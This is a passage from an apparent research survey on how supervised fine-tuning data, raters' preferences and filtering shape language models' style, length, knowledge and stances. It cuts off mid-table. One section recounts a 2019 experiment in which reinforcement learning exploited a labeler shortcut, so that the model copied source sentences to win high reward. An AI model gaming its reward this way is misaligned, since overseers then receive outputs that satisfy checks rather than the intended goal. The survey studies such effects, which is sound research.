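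None of these studies sampled the contractors who write for AI developers, who are often better paid and more closely supervised. The evidence about them comes from journalism. Futurism, citing documents obtained by the magazine Inc., describes a Scale AI program meant to have experts help train Google's models. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with "spam" that included "GPT-generated thought processes". HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays New Scientist interviews with paid trainers who use chatbots despite the rules. One trainer had a model write scenarios and another model produce the accompanying files. She said she first used a model only to check her work against the guidelines.

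Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for 404 Media that several contractors had been dismissed from OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the contractors were rating answers rather than writing them. Their reviewers are not allowed to use detection software, and instead look for signs such as repetitive phrasing, heavy use of the em dash and very quick work. If a developer screened demonstrations for the same signs, the screening would also filter for style, removing honest writers who often use dashes.

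So we know that the practice exists in commercial work, but not how common it is there. Where it happens, a dataset that the developer believes people wrote partly teaches the style of another company's model, and the labelers' own taste has less influence than the developer thinks.

### House style and length

Researchers sometimes write or choose the answers themselves, which avoids most shortcuts but gives their own taste more influence. The best-known example is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama base model on only 1,000 demonstrations. Three quarters came from online sources such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves, aiming for a uniform tone suited to a helpful assistant. Human raters judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time.

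The paper's explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis, a version of the view that SFT mostly selects among ways of responding that the base model already has. If that is right, most of what SFT adds is the style of the 1,000 examples, which someone has to choose. From Stack Exchange, the researchers discarded answers that were under 1,200 characters, over 4,096 characters or written in the first person. In a separate test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than one trained on unfiltered answers, on a six-point scale with ChatGPT as the judge. The filter removed short answers along with bad ones, so the test can't show which change helped.

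*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested length as the only criterion for selecting training answers. The researchers kept only the 1,000 longest answers from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 model-written answers of uneven quality. Language models acting as judges preferred the model trained on these answers to models trained on LIMA's curated examples, and to one trained on about 9,000 Alpaca answers that ChatGPT had scored highly. The model also stayed competitive on benchmarks of factual knowledge.

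That result reflects poorly on careful curation, but it doesn't show that length itself is the cause. Long answers usually contain more. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected chatbot answers had a median of 31 words and covered four themes, while the others had 12 words and covered one. Sorting by length also selects for certain prompts, since a request to classify a sentence gets a one-word answer and a request for an essay gets a long one. The 1,000 longest answers therefore come from explanation and writing tasks, which are also what people tend to ask chatbots for.

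Using language models as judges is a further problem because they tend to favor long answers, as human raters often do. Zhao and colleagues argue that GPT-4's preference for length can't explain the whole gain, but I would still want an experiment that separates the effect of length from that of content. An editor could shorten the long answers without dropping any points, and pad the short ones without adding any. If models trained on the shortened answers did just as well on correctness and usefulness as those trained on the original long answers, the gain would be due to content.

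Labelers who write long answers also influence the model more than concise colleagues do, regardless of who writes better, because every token adds to the SFT loss. If 90 demonstrations have 40 tokens each and 10 have 400, the ten long ones supply 53% of the training tokens. Developers can remove this effect by averaging the loss within each answer, though the model will still learn how long the answers are.

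### When the labeler and the model know different things

A labeler can write a careful, truthful answer that is still a bad example for a particular model. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, argued this in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. A model already stores many facts with varying confidence. If a demonstration states a fact the model hasn't stored, training may teach it to make claims its stored facts don't support. If the labeler writes "I don't know" about a fact the model has stored, training may teach it to withhold such facts. The right demonstration therefore depends on what the model has stored, which the labeler can't see. Schulman applied the same argument to answers copied from a stronger model. He saw reinforcement learning as a remedy, since it can reward the model for matching its answers to its confidence.

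The problem could arise from the way the loss is calculated. When a demonstration gives the year of an event, the year adds little to the loss if the model already expects it, but about 3.9 if the model assigns it a probability of 0.02. Training can reduce that loss by getting the model to store the year, but it can also make the model more likely to state some year confidently whenever a question asks for one.

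Suppose labelers answer 95% of questions and decline 5%, regardless of what the model knows, and the model knows the answers to 60% of new questions. If it copies their behavior exactly, it will answer without knowing on 38% of questions and withhold a known answer on 3%. The real error rates should be lower, because labelers and models both tend to know famous facts and miss obscure ones, so labelers are more likely to decline questions the model can't answer.

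*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested the first half of the argument. The researchers asked Google's PaLM 2-M factual questions many times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and sorted the facts by how reliably the model answered. They then fine-tuned it on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known before fine-tuning.

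Stopping early prevented most of this damage, because by then the model had fitted few of the unknown examples. Older recipes left plenty of time to memorize such examples, since InstructGPT's SFT baseline went through its demonstrations 16 times and LIMA 15 times. Some uncertain examples should stay in the training set, though, because the most useful questions were those the model answered correctly only some of the time, and training only on those it already answered reliably gave worse overall results.

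*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) examined how models answer unfamiliar questions. In a multiple-choice training set, the researchers changed only the answers to the unfamiliar questions. When those answers favored certain letters, the model's guesses on unfamiliar test questions favored the same letters. When those answers were all "I don't know", the model gave that response to unfamiliar test questions and mostly kept answering the familiar ones. This is the closest test of Schulman's mechanism because it changes the training examples and observes the effect on the model's behavior. It also suggests that a fairly small part of the dataset, the unfamiliar examples, determines how the model behaves at the limits of its knowledge.

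*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge from Token and Parameter Levels* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) supports the concern about mismatched knowledge with results from five Llama models fine-tuned on factual questions. Models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than those trained on 240, and results varied by over 12% depending on how well the model already knew the facts in its fine-tuning data.

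Two other papers limit the argument. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining alone should produce false statements about facts that appear rarely in the data, and argues that the problem persists because benchmarks give no credit for admitting doubt. Labelers' demonstrations are therefore at most one cause of false statements. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found that models encode more facts internally than they express in their answers, with an average relative gap of 40%. A developer who labels a fact "unknown" because the model failed to produce it may be training the model to claim ignorance of a fact it encodes.

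Most of these tests used short factual answers. A long demonstration mixes known and unknown claims, so it doesn't fit into one category. The problem largely disappears when the prompt supplies the facts, as in summarizing a document. For other prompts, I think there is good evidence that demonstrations shape how a model responds to questions it can't answer, but much weaker evidence about how much of any deployed model's overconfidence comes from them. InstructGPT's SFT baseline may show the opposite fault, since it gave many true but uninformative answers.

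### Who writes demonstrations now

Developers have relied less on human-written answers since 2023. For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 high-quality demonstrations, because the SFT model's answers were often as good as the labelers'. It had the labelers compare answers instead. Nvidia reported in its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) that models had generated over 98% of the data used in SFT and preference training, and that only about 20,000 examples were human-annotated.

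The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that an older DeepSeek model drafted answers for writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked them. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model trained to reason at length, most of the roughly 800,000 SFT examples were reasoning samples that DeepSeek had generated and filtered. Annotators also cleaned up the much smaller set of examples used to start the training.

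NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), the report on a Korean reasoning model, says that the model's SFT data came from open-source and in-house collections. Filters checked the format, whether code compiled and whether the language was right, and language models judged the quality of what was left. The report doesn't credit particular people with the answers, which is fairly typical, as developers usually describe how they filtered answers more precisely than who or what wrote them. They also publish less about closed models, so these examples are better evidence of a trend than of an industry average.

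People still influence such data, but mostly indirectly. The teacher model, which writes the drafts, has usually been through SFT and preference training, and its answers reflect the preferences it learned there. Editing changes less than it appears to. If a teacher writes a 300-token answer and an annotator corrects a date and rewrites one sentence, perhaps 20 tokens change. The annotator may have fixed the only error, but the length, layout and tone still come from the teacher, and they make up most of what the SFT loss measures.

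Written guidelines may now have more direct influence than they did when labelers had to interpret them. In *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI gave a model its written safety policies, had it reason about them while answering, filtered the answers with another model, and used the rest for SFT. No one wrote example answers by hand. The few people who drafted the policies took over part of the work that dozens of labelers had done, and their wording reached every example without depending on a labeler's memory or stamina.

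Human choices can also enter before SFT starts. NAVER's researchers set some of the quality thresholds for their pretraining text by inspecting documents with an internal reviewer. They also added synthetic text written by their own models, including, in the last stage of pretraining, long reasoning samples that had passed a filter. For a base model like this, the KL divergence from base to SFT model doesn't measure all of the selection, because people and tuned models had already shaped the base model.

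Model-written answers also change the knowledge gap. When a developer trains a model on its own filtered drafts, the drafts mostly contain facts the model could already produce. Answers from a stronger teacher model bring back the problem Schulman described, with the teacher in the labeler's place. An annotator who checks that each fact is true won't notice when the smaller model doesn't know it.

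## Keeping only the answers that raters score highly

Many developers who no longer ask people to write demonstrations still ask them to score model-written answers, and train on the answers with the highest scores. OpenAI trained several early models on highly rated answers using a method it called FeedME. Its model index described the method as SFT on human-written demonstrations and model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The method doesn't need a reward model, so it's useful for studying how raters' tastes might enter a model through SFT alone.

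### text-davinci-002 and the wrong suspect

The best-known FeedME model is text-davinci-002. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* confirms that OpenAI trained it with SFT and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Scale supplied human feedback to OpenAI, so it had an interest in praising the newer model. Before OpenAI published its training methods, many users assumed that text-davinci-002 was the model described in the InstructGPT paper and was trained with reinforcement learning.

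*Mysteries of mode collapse*, by the pseudonymous researcher janus, describes mode collapse, in which a model puts most of its probability on a few outputs when many others would be equally good. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favoring 42. The model text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. With other wordings, its most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%.

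The model also had stock replies. If asked "are bugs real?", it often answered that there was no one answer to the question. When janus changed some words partway through that reply, the model tended to return to the same closing sentence. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to 1.4 made little difference, and raising it to 1.9 produced nonsense. If training had only sharpened all of the base model's probabilities by the same amount, a higher temperature would have reversed the change, so training had done more than that. The examples can exaggerate the effect, though. Another user entered the question alone and found that the evasive reply had a probability of about 36%, while some form of "yes" had a probability of about half.

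janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on this model, so janus changed the title and added a correction.

Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, later repeated some of the tests for *rlhf does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*. They compared both tuned models with code-davinci-002, their shared base model. The spike at 97 didn't appear in the RLHF model. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model wasn't consistently more varied than the tuned ones. Another supposed symptom, a story whose narrator kept walking out, also appeared in samples from davinci, which had no such tuning.

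Reinforcement learning on text-davinci-002 itself therefore can't explain the model's narrowness, but reinforcement learning might still have contributed indirectly. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their tendencies through SFT.

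The tests also don't show that the 7-out-of-7 filter caused the narrowing. Raters score answers individually and have no reason to score 97 higher than 41, so the filter should leave each number's share of the answers unchanged. A small sample is a more likely explanation for the favorite number. If the training data contained only four requests for a random number and three of the answers happened to be 97, repeated passes over the data would teach the model to answer 97. Raters' preferences are a more plausible cause of the "no one answer" reply, because it offends nobody and contains no fact to get wrong. OpenAI may also have wanted some of the narrowing. A model that is 80% sure of something should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" 80% of the time and "no" the rest.

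RLHF also doesn't appear to restore variety. A commenter on the follow-up post found text-davinci-003 far more stubborn than text-davinci-002 when writing poetry, and pointed out that measuring randomness one token at a time can miss this. Stories can differ in nearly every word and still all end with a wedding. The near-certainty of text-davinci-003 on Santurkar and colleagues' survey questions also suggests a lack of variety. In Scale's tests, it rhymed much better than text-davinci-002, and its summaries were about 65% longer. When Scale asked for one sentence, it averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. The two kinds of training seem to have narrowed the models in different ways.

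To isolate the effect of keeping only highly rated drafts, OpenAI would have had to fine-tune two copies of code-davinci-002, one on drafts rated 7 and the other on randomly chosen drafts, with the same prompts and drafting models for both. Without that comparison, text-davinci-002 is good evidence that SFT can produce narrow answers, but we can't conclude much from it about why.

### What raters reward

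Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) collected the kind of human choices that such a filter uses for *AlpacaFarm*. They tested 34 crowdworkers and hired the 16 who agreed with the researchers' labels more than 70% of the time. They instructed raters to consider whether an answer was helpful, natural and accurate, and which answer they preferred "based on your aesthetics".

The raters chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. Like the tests of long training answers, these figures don't separate format from content, so some of the preference may reflect better content.

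Length could still change which model won. In the human ratings, a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning beat text-davinci-003 55.1% of the time, while ChatGPT beat it 52.9% of the time. Dubois and colleagues think ChatGPT scored lower because they had told it to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. In a related test with a model as the judge and no such limit, ChatGPT won 89% of the time and the small model 44%.

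Confidence also makes mistakes harder for raters to notice. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* compared crowdworkers' error reports with experts'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors and inconsistencies in general, and were more likely to miss them in assertive answers. This held both when the model was prompted to be more or less assertive and when annotators rated how assertive its answers sounded. Assertiveness had no significant effect on reports of contradictions, irrelevance or bad formatting, which a reader can spot without knowing the subject.

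Raters had some reason to dislike timid answers. Telling the model to be less assertive raised its rate of refusal errors from 3.5% to 24%, and raters should mark those errors down. Raters can also overlook an answer's strengths. The experts found fewer factual errors in more complex answers, but the crowdworkers' estimates of those errors didn't vary significantly with complexity.

Neither experiment varied whether an answer agreed with the user. How agreement affects which answers a filter keeps would depend on what the raters know. Suppose a user writes, "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon, so how wide must it be?" Raters who share the mistake may give a low score to an answer that corrects it, and the filter would then remove that answer from the training set. Raters who know better would score the correction higher. A developer could measure the effect of agreement by attaching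 opposite opinions to the same question and checking whether raters score the same answer differently.

There's even less evidence that people generally prefer familiar phrasing, since Juzek and Ward's participants didn't significantly favor the words ChatGPT overuses. But a filter can spread a stock phrase without any rater preferring it, if the phrase often appears in answers that raters approve for other reasons.

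### What a model learns from the winners

To find out what a model learns from raters' choices, Dubois and colleagues trained one on them. They first fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model, on 10,000 demonstrations from the model-written Alpaca set. The resulting SFT model wrote two answers to each of 10,000 new instructions, and raters chose the better one. The researchers then used a version of FeedME, continuing SFT on the chosen answers.

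The researchers also used the raters' choices to train a reward model. In expert iteration, the SFT model drafts several answers to each new instruction, the reward model picks the best, and SFT continues on the winners. Best-of-16 sampling skips that last step and simply returns the best of 16 drafts to the user. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains the model against the reward model's scores. Human raters compared each result with text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions:

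| Method | Human win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B base model | 6.5% | 951 |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% | 278 |
| Further SFT on answers raters chose (FeedME variant) | 37.9% | 371 |
| Further SFT on the reward model's picks (expert iteration) | 45.7% | 458 |
| Best-of-16 sampling, no further training | 51% | 565 |
| PPO | 55.1% | 624 to 683 |

The first round of SFT accounts for most of the improvement over the base model. After further training on the raters' choices, the model did worse with human judges. Each tuned model's margin of error is about 1.7 points, so chance in the ratings probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But when Dubois and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated raters, the two models scored about the same (36.6% and 36.7%). The safest conclusion is that this filter brought no benefit.

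The experiment's filter was very mild, though. Choosing the better of two drafts applies at most 0.19 nats of selection, and a rater has to choose a winner even when both drafts are bad, whereas OpenAI's labelers could withhold a 7 from both. OpenAI also mixed in human demonstrations and used a much larger model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well FeedME worked at OpenAI. Dubois and colleagues note that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 already performed very well without reinforcement learning.

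The answers did get longer, by 94 characters or about a third. It's tempting to put this down to the raters' preference for length, but the arithmetic doesn't fit well. Suppose the two drafts for an instruction differ by 200 characters on average, and raters choose the longer one 62% of the time whatever the gap. The chosen drafts are then longer than the average draft by

$$(0.62 - 0.5) \times 200 = 24 \text{ characters}$$

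Even always choosing the longer draft would add only 100. Raters may have preferred the longer draft more strongly when the gap was wide, which would add more than 24. Temperature is another possible cause, because the researchers sampled the drafts at 1.0 and the final answers at 0.7. The drafts may therefore have been longer already, and training on any of them could have lengthened the answers. Training a third model on randomly chosen drafts would separate these explanations.

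Expert iteration gives a better hint about what SFT learns from selected answers. Best-of-16 sampling made answers 288 characters longer than the SFT model's and raised the win rate by about 6.7 points. The model trained to imitate answers selected this way gained 181 characters, or 63% of the added length, but its win rate rose only 1.4 points, about a fifth of the best-of-16 gain and within the margin of error. It seems to have learned the length of the winning answers more readily than the other qualities that made them win. The difference in temperature complicates this comparison too, since the best-of-16 drafts also came from the higher setting.

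### When a reward model does the scoring

Having people score every draft is expensive, so larger developers often use a reward model to select the SFT data. Meta did this for *Llama 2* after a first round of SFT on written demonstrations. For that round, it set aside millions of third-party examples, used a smaller number from its own vendors, and reports notably better results. Data from different vendors led to markedly different models. Meta also checked 180 examples by hand, found that its SFT model's answers were often competitive with the labelers', and moved more of its annotation budget to comparisons.

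Labelers went on to make about 1.4 million comparisons, which Meta used with public datasets to train its reward models. For each prompt, the latest chat model generated several answers, and Meta fine-tuned on the one the reward model scored highest, treating it as the "new gold standard". Meta used only this method, which it calls rejection sampling, for the early RLHF versions and later added PPO on top. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated the answers. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the best of them, which also gave them some of the larger model's style.

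Repeated filtering weakened at least one skill. Up to the third version, Meta trained each model only on samples from the version before, and the third was worse than its predecessors at writing lines that rhyme. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions and says that performance improved considerably, but it gives no figures. Adding these samples resembles the use of reference data to limit drift in Ferbach and colleagues' theory. The skill could have faded because few of the winning answers used rhyme, so the loss doesn't show that raters disliked it.

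Meta kept the method for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it typically drew between 10 and 30 answers per prompt from its latest or most suitable chat model and added the one the reward model scored highest to the SFT data. By the best-of-n formula, each round applies at most 1.4 nats of selection with 10 answers and 2.4 nats with 30. The reward model is trained before the SFT model, so raters' preferences reach the SFT model through the reward model's predictions, along with any mistakes in those predictions.

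### Copied sentences

An early OpenAI experiment shows how strongly preference training can amplify a shortcut that labelers take. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers chose the best of four summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on 60,000 of these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

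The model learned to copy sentences word for word from the source text. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. They chose the first three sentences of the source over the human-written summaries even more often, 97% of the time for Reddit and 89% for news.

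Ziegler and colleagues had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, but hadn't mentioned copying. They suspect that some labelers mainly checked whether a summary matched the source, because this was quick to do. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For an SFT model trained on human summaries, only 8 and 19 were accurate, because it often paraphrased badly. The labelers rewarded accuracy at the expense of the fresh, condensed wording that the researchers also wanted.

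SFT on the labelers' choices would probably have moved the model in the same direction, but less far. Before training, GPT-2 began 10.4% of its news summaries with the first three words of the article. Suppose labelers had chosen such a summary whenever at least one of the four drafts began that way. The share among the chosen summaries would then have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.104)^4 = 35.5\%$$

and a model that imitated them perfectly would have reached the same figure. Reinforcement learning reached 77.6%. For Reddit posts, the starting share was 1.3%, the most that one round of filtering could produce is 5.1%, and reinforcement learning reached 28.3%. The rest required something beyond one round of choosing among GPT-2's original drafts, such as repeated filtering or a search for higher rewards.

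The starting model also mattered. When the researchers applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to a model already fine-tuned on human summaries, it copied only 6% of its Reddit sentences and 30% of its news sentences. It kept paraphrasing even though the training otherwise favored copying. Much of the inaccuracy remained too, with only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries accurate. This is unusually direct evidence that behavior learned in SFT, including unwanted behavior, can persist through later preference training.

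### Whether a stricter threshold removes the bias

Keeping only answers rated 7 out of 7 removes many visibly bad answers. Whether it also removes a bias depends on what separates the top-rated answers from those just below them. Even if an answer has to be excellent to earn a 7, raters' quirks may affect which excellent answers get a 7 rather than a 6.

Suppose a score adds up three independent parts: quality $Q$, half the weight for length $L$, and the rater's random error $\varepsilon$.

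$$S = Q + 0.5L + \varepsilon$$

If each part has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the top 10% of answers are on average 1.17 standard deviations better than a typical draft and 0.58 standard deviations longer. The top 1% are 1.78 better and 0.89 longer. Tightening the threshold therefore increases quality and excess length in the same proportion.

The result is worse if quality stops varying near the top of the scale. For example, 600 answers might score 6 and 400 might score 7, with 90% correct in both groups, but 30% of the 6s long compared with 60% of the 7s. Dropping the 6s leaves accuracy at 90% and raises the share of long answers from 42% to 60%, because only the raters' taste separated the 7s from the 6s.

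Meta's figures suggest that scores lose information when the candidates are close. In *Llama 2*, the helpfulness reward model scored the rater's preferred answer higher in 80.7% of helpfulness comparisons where the rater called one answer significantly better. That fell to 54.7%, close to chance, where the rater saw a negligible difference or was unsure. Human raters also agreed with each other less on similar answers. If all 30 drafts for a prompt are good, choosing among them mostly involves these close comparisons. The drafts can still differ in length and confidence, and those differences can decide the winner if the reward model has learned to favor longer or more confident answers.

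A strict threshold works when the score still tracks the target quality among the top-scoring answers. If 99% of the 7s and 90% of the 6s were correct, and both groups were equally long, dropping the 6s would improve accuracy without affecting length. A strict threshold also does no extra harm if raters stop preferring more of a trait past some point, for example if they mark down one-word answers but don't care about length after the first paragraph.

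Before discarding anything, developers can check which case they have by taking a random sample of answers scored 6 and 7 for the same prompts, hiding the scores, and having someone who can verify the answers grade them for correctness. Reusing the original raters would be a weak test, since they could miss the same errors in the confident answers again.

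## Measuring what fine-tuning changed and whether later training undoes it

To find out what a model learned from fine-tuning, a developer can run the base model, the SFT model and the final model on the same prompts and compare their answers. Grading a sample of the training answers only shows what the model could have learned from them. Differences between the base and SFT models come from SFT, and differences between the SFT and final models come from later training. The KL decomposition gives the size of these changes in nats, but it doesn't show whether the model became more confident, more long-winded or more accurate.

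### Running the comparison

The prompts should be ones that nobody used in training, and some should cover subjects missing from the demonstrations. Each model answers every prompt several times, at the same temperature and with the same length limit. The developer then scores four things separately:

| What to score | One way to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Length, and the share of answers with lists or hedges | Longer answers may contain more |
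| Stance | Share of answers that support, oppose or stay neutral on a question of values | Refusals and balanced answers both look neutral |
| Diversity | Average difference in meaning among answers to one prompt | Diversity also falls when wrong answers disappear |
| Accuracy | Share of answers that match an answer key | A strict match can fail a correct but chatty answer |

At least one measure of quality has to be independent of raters, because they may share the labelers' preference for confident answers. Accuracy against an answer key usually works for this purpose.

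Base models are hard to compare with fine-tuned ones because they don't always answer. If the developer counts non-answers as neutral or wrong, SFT will seem to have changed the model's stance or knowledge when it only taught the model to answer. Putting a few solved examples in the base model's prompt makes the comparison fairer. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used three fixed examples and a written instruction, with no training. They report that base models prompted this way could match or beat Mistral 7B after SFT and Llama 2 70B after SFT and RLHF. However, they wrote the examples like a chatbot's answers, with lists and an engaging summary, so the prompt also reflected their own taste. Plainly worded examples would make a better baseline.

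For any measure $m$, the share of SFT's change that later training undid is

$$U = \frac{m_{\text{SFT}} - m_{\text{final}}}{m_{\text{SFT}} - m_{\text{base}}}$$

A $U$ of 1 means the final model has returned to the base model's value, 0 means later training did not change the measure, and a negative value means later training moved it further in the same direction as fine-tuning. For the model whose share of confident answers rose from 50% to 90% with fine-tuning and then to 95% with later training, $U$ is −0.125.

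The ratio means little unless SFT changed the measure by more than chance would. Suppose a developer uses 50 prompts and the change has a standard deviation of 0.3 across them. The standard error of the average change is then $0.3/\sqrt{50} = 0.042$, so a change smaller than about 0.08 could easily be noise. The average can also return to its old value even though the model is now confident about different questions, which comparing the models prompt by prompt can reveal.

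### What raters missed in imitation models

Ratings alone can mislead, as models trained to imitate ChatGPT show. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, with no preference training. On 255 new prompts, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

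However, the same kind of training lowered accuracy when answers were scored against an answer key. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA base model used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 99% after 20 million tokens of training and 98% for the most heavily trained model.

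The researchers also drew a second ChatGPT answer for each prompt and found that it contained a list 83% of the time. That figure is a useful ceiling because ChatGPT matches itself no more often than that. A developer could do the same with people by having two labelers answer some of the same held-out prompts. If the labelers share a trait 60% of the time and the SFT model shares it with either of them 58% of the time, the model has copied nearly as much of that trait as it could.

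Some of the fall in accuracy may be due to format. Natural Questions requires short answers, which the researchers scored by exact match, and they suspect that conversational training data conflicts with the benchmarks. When they trained the 13-billion-parameter model on short ChatGPT-generated questions and answers in the style of the test, its score rose from 20 to 27. So SFT can raise accuracy on tasks that the data covers. The human evaluation also covered different tasks from the benchmarks, because the researchers had removed coding questions from it.

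The experiment shows that raters can approve of a model whose measured knowledge has not improved. Replacing the human raters with GPT-4 wouldn't have helped, since its ratings followed the same trends. Because ChatGPT wrote the training answers, the experiment doesn't show that labelers' demonstrations have the same effect.

### Which tokens change

Fine-tuning also mostly changes style at the level of individual tokens. Lin and colleagues had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. Over 1,000 questions, Llama 2's base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

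The tokens outside the top three were mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "However", "Here", "sorry" and the start of "Remember". The base model would have chosen most of the factual words too. The two models differed most at the beginning of an answer and less as it went on.

In three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three, a little below the 7.8% implied by the 92.2% figure. Two of the tuned models had been through SFT only, so SFT alone can evidently shift this many tokens. The third, Llama 2's chat model, had also been through RLHF, so the effects of SFT and RLHF on it again can't be separated.

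The method also understates two kinds of change. If the base model gives "Yes" a probability of 51% and the tuned model gives it 99%, both rank "Yes" first, so the position counts as unchanged even though the tuned model now almost never says "No". The base model is also always given the tuned model's opening, so it tends to continue the same argument. If the tuned answer begins "No, because" where the base model would have said "Yes", the base model may then predict every later word, and a hundred-token answer with the opposite conclusion would count as having one changed token. So although the result is good evidence about where facts come from, it is only weak evidence that SFT doesn't change a model's opinions.

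*Nudging* (2024) made similar comparisons with larger Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models and found that base and tuned models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. Several continuations are probably acceptable at those points, so habits in the training data can most affect which one the tuned model chooses. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' method to models trained on reasoning problems and found that GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, changed the base model's token choices much less than SFT did. Many of the tokens that SFT changed concerned what to say and how to present it, rather than how to reason.

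### Stances during SFT

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through both stages of training. They turned prompts written by people in 75 countries into questions and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. A model answered each of the 550 questions five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities.

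To check the classifier, two of the researchers reviewed 100 classifications, with 92% agreement. They also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels with GPT-4o's over 25,000 answers, and the two models chose the same label about 93% of the time. The measure relies on a model's judgment rather than human raters' preferences.

The researchers fine-tuned four base models: Llama 3 with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 billion and 8 billion. They trained each model on one of two datasets. WildChat contains conversations between real users and OpenAI's chatbot, and Alpaca contains shorter, task-like requests with answers from text-davinci-003.

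The choice of dataset largely determined the model's stance. On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers by 0.38, while Alpaca raised it by 0.01 and raised the supportive share by 0.15. The WildChat change came within the first 9% of training. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps in a run of roughly 6,000, so 9% is about the earliest they could have detected it.

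These shifts match the stances in the training data. To estimate each dataset's stance, the researchers retrieved the examples most similar to their test questions and classified them the same way. In WildChat, 72.3% were neutral, and in Alpaca, 67% were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples they examined further, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced answer. A model trained on WildChat may therefore seem even-handed partly because it has learned to decline. Developers who measure stance should count refusals separately from balanced answers.

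Other models wrote the answers in both datasets, so the study shows the influence of SFT data, not of human labelers. OpenAI's raters probably affected Alpaca indirectly, because text-davinci-003, which wrote its answers, had been trained with RLHF. Nobody has traced how much of Alpaca's supportive tone came from the raters. Nobody seems to have chosen either dataset for its opinions.

### Stances during preference training

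Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with PPO, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and a third method, SimPO, which learns from comparisons as DPO does but has no reference policy. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and aims for a fixed margin between them. The researchers conclude that later training caused "minimal to no value drift". On UltraFeedback, a set of model-written answers with AI-generated ratings, the average stance probabilities changed as follows:

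| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change action | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
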